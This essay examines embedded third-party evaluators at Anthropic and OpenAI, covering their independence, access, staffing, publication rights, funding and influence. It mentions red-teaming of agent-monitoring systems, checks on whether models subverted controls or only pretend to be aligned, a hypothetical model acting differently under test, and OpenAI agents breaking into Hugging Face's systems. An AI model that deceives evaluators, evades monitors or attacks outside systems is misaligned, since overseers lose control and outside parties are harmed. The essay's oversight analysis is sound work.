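An evaluator's independence depends on what it would lose by publishing a damaging finding. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no compensation for its evaluation work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. METR would therefore lose no fee, but it could lose that access, and it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

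Evaluators can resist that pressure more easily when they have more money. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably keep paying its staff if one company cut off its access.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, as OpenAI does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gets to approve each member of the research team in many cases. A company has to vet people who will see its most valuable secrets, but the power to reject them would also let it turn away a known critic. Evaluators could discourage this by publishing how many of their proposed staff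 the company had rejected.

Goodfire is the hardest case to classify. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but OpenAI remains a possible buyer. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. That work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as outside scrutiny if its main readers are the people whose work it examines.

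### Sufficient access

An evaluator has enough access if they could have found the evidence that would prove the company wrong. For Heron, the invented model from earlier, access to a version that doesn't refuse requests would keep them from mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge. To find out whether Heron behaves differently when it recognises a test, they might need to examine its internal workings or its training data. If staff ran the test twice and reported the better result, the evaluator would need the company's records to discover this.

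*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. It called for auditors to be able to inspect and further train the model, and to see information about how the developer built and tested it. The most open companies have since moved far enough that, under the new arrangements, disputes are about which staff an evaluator may talk to.

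At Anthropic, staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. At OpenAI, only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. None of the four can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports.

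The last restriction is probably the most harmful. The engineer who discovers that Heron's biology filter is off would have to tell her employer that she wanted to talk to the evaluators, and many engineers in her position would say nothing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, but this helps only if the evaluators already know whom to ask for.

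OpenAI's defence, that it gives evaluators the material that matters most for the claims they are checking, is partly convincing. For example, Apollo will assess the claim that models haven't tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. It gets access to the monitoring systems as well as a list of the behaviour they flagged, so it can test how much they miss. The list alone couldn't establish the claim, because it would omit whatever the monitors missed.

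Companies also have real security concerns. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably worry that a future attack might. Having evaluators work on company computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, greatly reduces that risk.

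Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, and METR now works with both Anthropic and a competitor. METR keeps its Anthropic team separate even from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Withholding the architecture could still matter, because a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

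### Competence and time

Evaluators need the skill to recognise a bad test and enough time to investigate unexpected results. Anthropic's definition of expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can fail, for example because a model only pretends to be aligned.

Small teams can find a lot if their task is narrow. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent the same amount of time doing this at OpenAI and also found several. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders notice things that company staff miss, but little evidence of how well six people could watch over everything a large developer does.

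Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist who objected that six people can't audit a frontier lab, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

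The number of embedded evaluators is a sensible test, but only a partial one. Six people who choose their own questions may be more useful than thirty working through the company's list. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. If the worst behaviour appeared in a different run, METR could not find it, however many people it sent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement is less extensive than the alignment assessment METR proposed.

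### Freedom to publish

A company that commits to non-interference lets outside evaluators write and publish their findings without suppression. The best test of such a commitment is whether the public would hear about the worst thing an evaluator could discover, with the reasons, while it still mattered.

Reuters reported days before Anthropic's announcement that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

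SecureBio has much weaker rights, since it can't publish without Anthropic's approval. A biological weapons review is the most likely to contain dangerous details, which justifies removing them but doesn't justify letting Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lies somewhere in between. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

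If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been down for a week, Apollo would first look for the outage in the logs. If the logs were missing or off limits, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. OpenAI could decline, and Apollo could then report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but might never learn about the outage.

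Under the present terms, what Apollo is free to say depends largely on its access to logs. There is a fair argument for the rule, because people misremember and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But reporters and auditors deal with unreliable witnesses without giving the organisation they are investigating control over testimony. Apollo could publish the engineer's account as unconfirmed, alongside OpenAI's reply.

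OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help establish best practices. However, a month before OpenAI signed these agreements, METR had proposed private interviews, prompt publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. These proposals aren't an agreed industry standard, but OpenAI could have adopted them.

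### A decision the finding can still change

An evaluator can meet the other four conditions and still have no effect. The simplest test is to identify the decision the finding is meant to inform and check whether the company will receive the finding before it decides.

The best evidence on what happens to evaluators' findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks.

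Of these findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They counted only concrete measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

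The share of serious findings that companies ignored may be lower than 86%, because the study counts a company as not having responded if it fixed a flaw quietly or announced the fix without crediting the tester. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out. And because the sample contains only published reports, it probably misses some problems that testers reported privately and companies fixed before release, which are the cases where outside testing is most likely to work.

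The study establishes that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a finding. This is a serious problem in itself, and companies could fix much of it with little effort by publishing, for each significant finding, whether they accept it, what they changed and who checked that the change worked. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and following up.

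Embedding should let evaluators raise objections earlier. METR already evaluates some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but by then the company has spent heavily on training and wants to launch. An evaluator who sees checkpoints can object during training, and OpenAI's programme focuses on models during training and internal use. However, Apollo's team of six will work there for four months. If it started in mid-November, it would finish in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI might release a new model before then. Apollo would have more influence if it could report urgent findings to OpenAI immediately and later publish when it reported them.

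### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR had a much shorter engagement at OpenAI in the summer, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI initially gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

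The investigation was weakest on time. Its three investigators worked for six days, a total of 18 person-days, while Apollo's six people will have about 500 person-days over four months, roughly 28 times as many. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

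These admissions make the report more trustworthy but limit what readers can conclude from it. Its accounts of specific events that the investigators checked in the records are good evidence, but its claims that something never happened are much weaker, because an AI agent may have overlooked it and nobody had time to reread everything.

METR doesn't accept payment for such work, which supported the investigation's independence, but its access depended on repeated invitations from OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI could have stopped inviting METR after the first two days. On 28 July, METR had published a proposal covering the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might need and how investigators should share their findings. If companies agreed to terms like these before an incident, they couldn't set the length of an investigation after learning how embarrassing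 it might be.

METR published its findings on 26 August, early enough to inform OpenAI's later decisions about safeguards. Greenblatt was evidently able to criticise the quality of the analysis in public, although the publication date alone doesn't show how freely the investigators could write. METR called the investigation "brief", so citing it as a full independent inquiry would overstate what METR claimed.

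### Who should pay the evaluators, and who should choose them

There are good reasons to have companies pay for embedded evaluators. They create the risk and profit from the models, so it seems unfair to make taxpayers or charitable donors pay. They can also afford enough evaluators. If each one costs $1 million a year, including salary and computing, teams of six at five companies would cost $30 million a year. METR's $71 million would cover that for less than two and a half years, even if METR spent nothing on its other projects, and Krell would want bigger teams.

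The case against embedding evaluators is that they may become reluctant to upset their clients. If an evaluation firm earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from Heron's developer, losing that client would cut its income by 40%. The firm's managers would keep this in mind even if nobody threatened them. Companies can reduce the pressure with fixed fees and long contracts that they can't cancel over an unwelcome result, but the managers will still be thinking about renewal.

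Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on AI companies for income. Government institutes already test models in the UK and the United States, and OpenAI listed both as free of financial ties. Officials can also handle secrets that a company wouldn't show a private firm. But public institutes must compete with AI companies for staff, and their budgets depend on politics. A government that sees its AI companies as national champions may also not welcome a damaging report.

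With pooled funding, every large developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and an independent board would hire the evaluators. A harsh report on Heron's developer then wouldn't directly cost the evaluator any money, because the developer couldn't withdraw its share. The companies would still share an interest in a small fund and a friendly board, so the board would need members they didn't appoint.

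If a regulator assigned evaluators, Heron's developer might still pay them, but the regulator would decide whom to use and when to replace them. An evaluator would no longer gain business by being lenient. The regulator would need enough expertise to recognise good evaluators and enough independence from the industry not to assign weak ones. It would also need legal authority, which even Illinois hasn't provided, since developers there will hire their own auditors.

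Having a regulator assign evaluators and paying them from pooled fees seems the best of these options, because the company would then control neither the choice of evaluator nor the money. Evaluators paid from a common fund but not assigned could still depend on a company's invitation, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. If a regulator assigned the evaluators but each company negotiated the fee, a company could offer too little for a proper evaluation.

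Amodei has called for something close to compulsory assignment. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified third parties to test models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated research risks, and a government agency that can block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. He bases the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. An agency with that power would also satisfy the condition missing from Anthropic's list, because a company couldn't release a model before reading the findings.

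Companies can give up some control over selection before a law requires it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must already approve the reviewers when the company's policy requires an outside review. Anthropic could also let the Trust choose its embedded evaluators, and OpenAI could give a similar role to a body outside its management.
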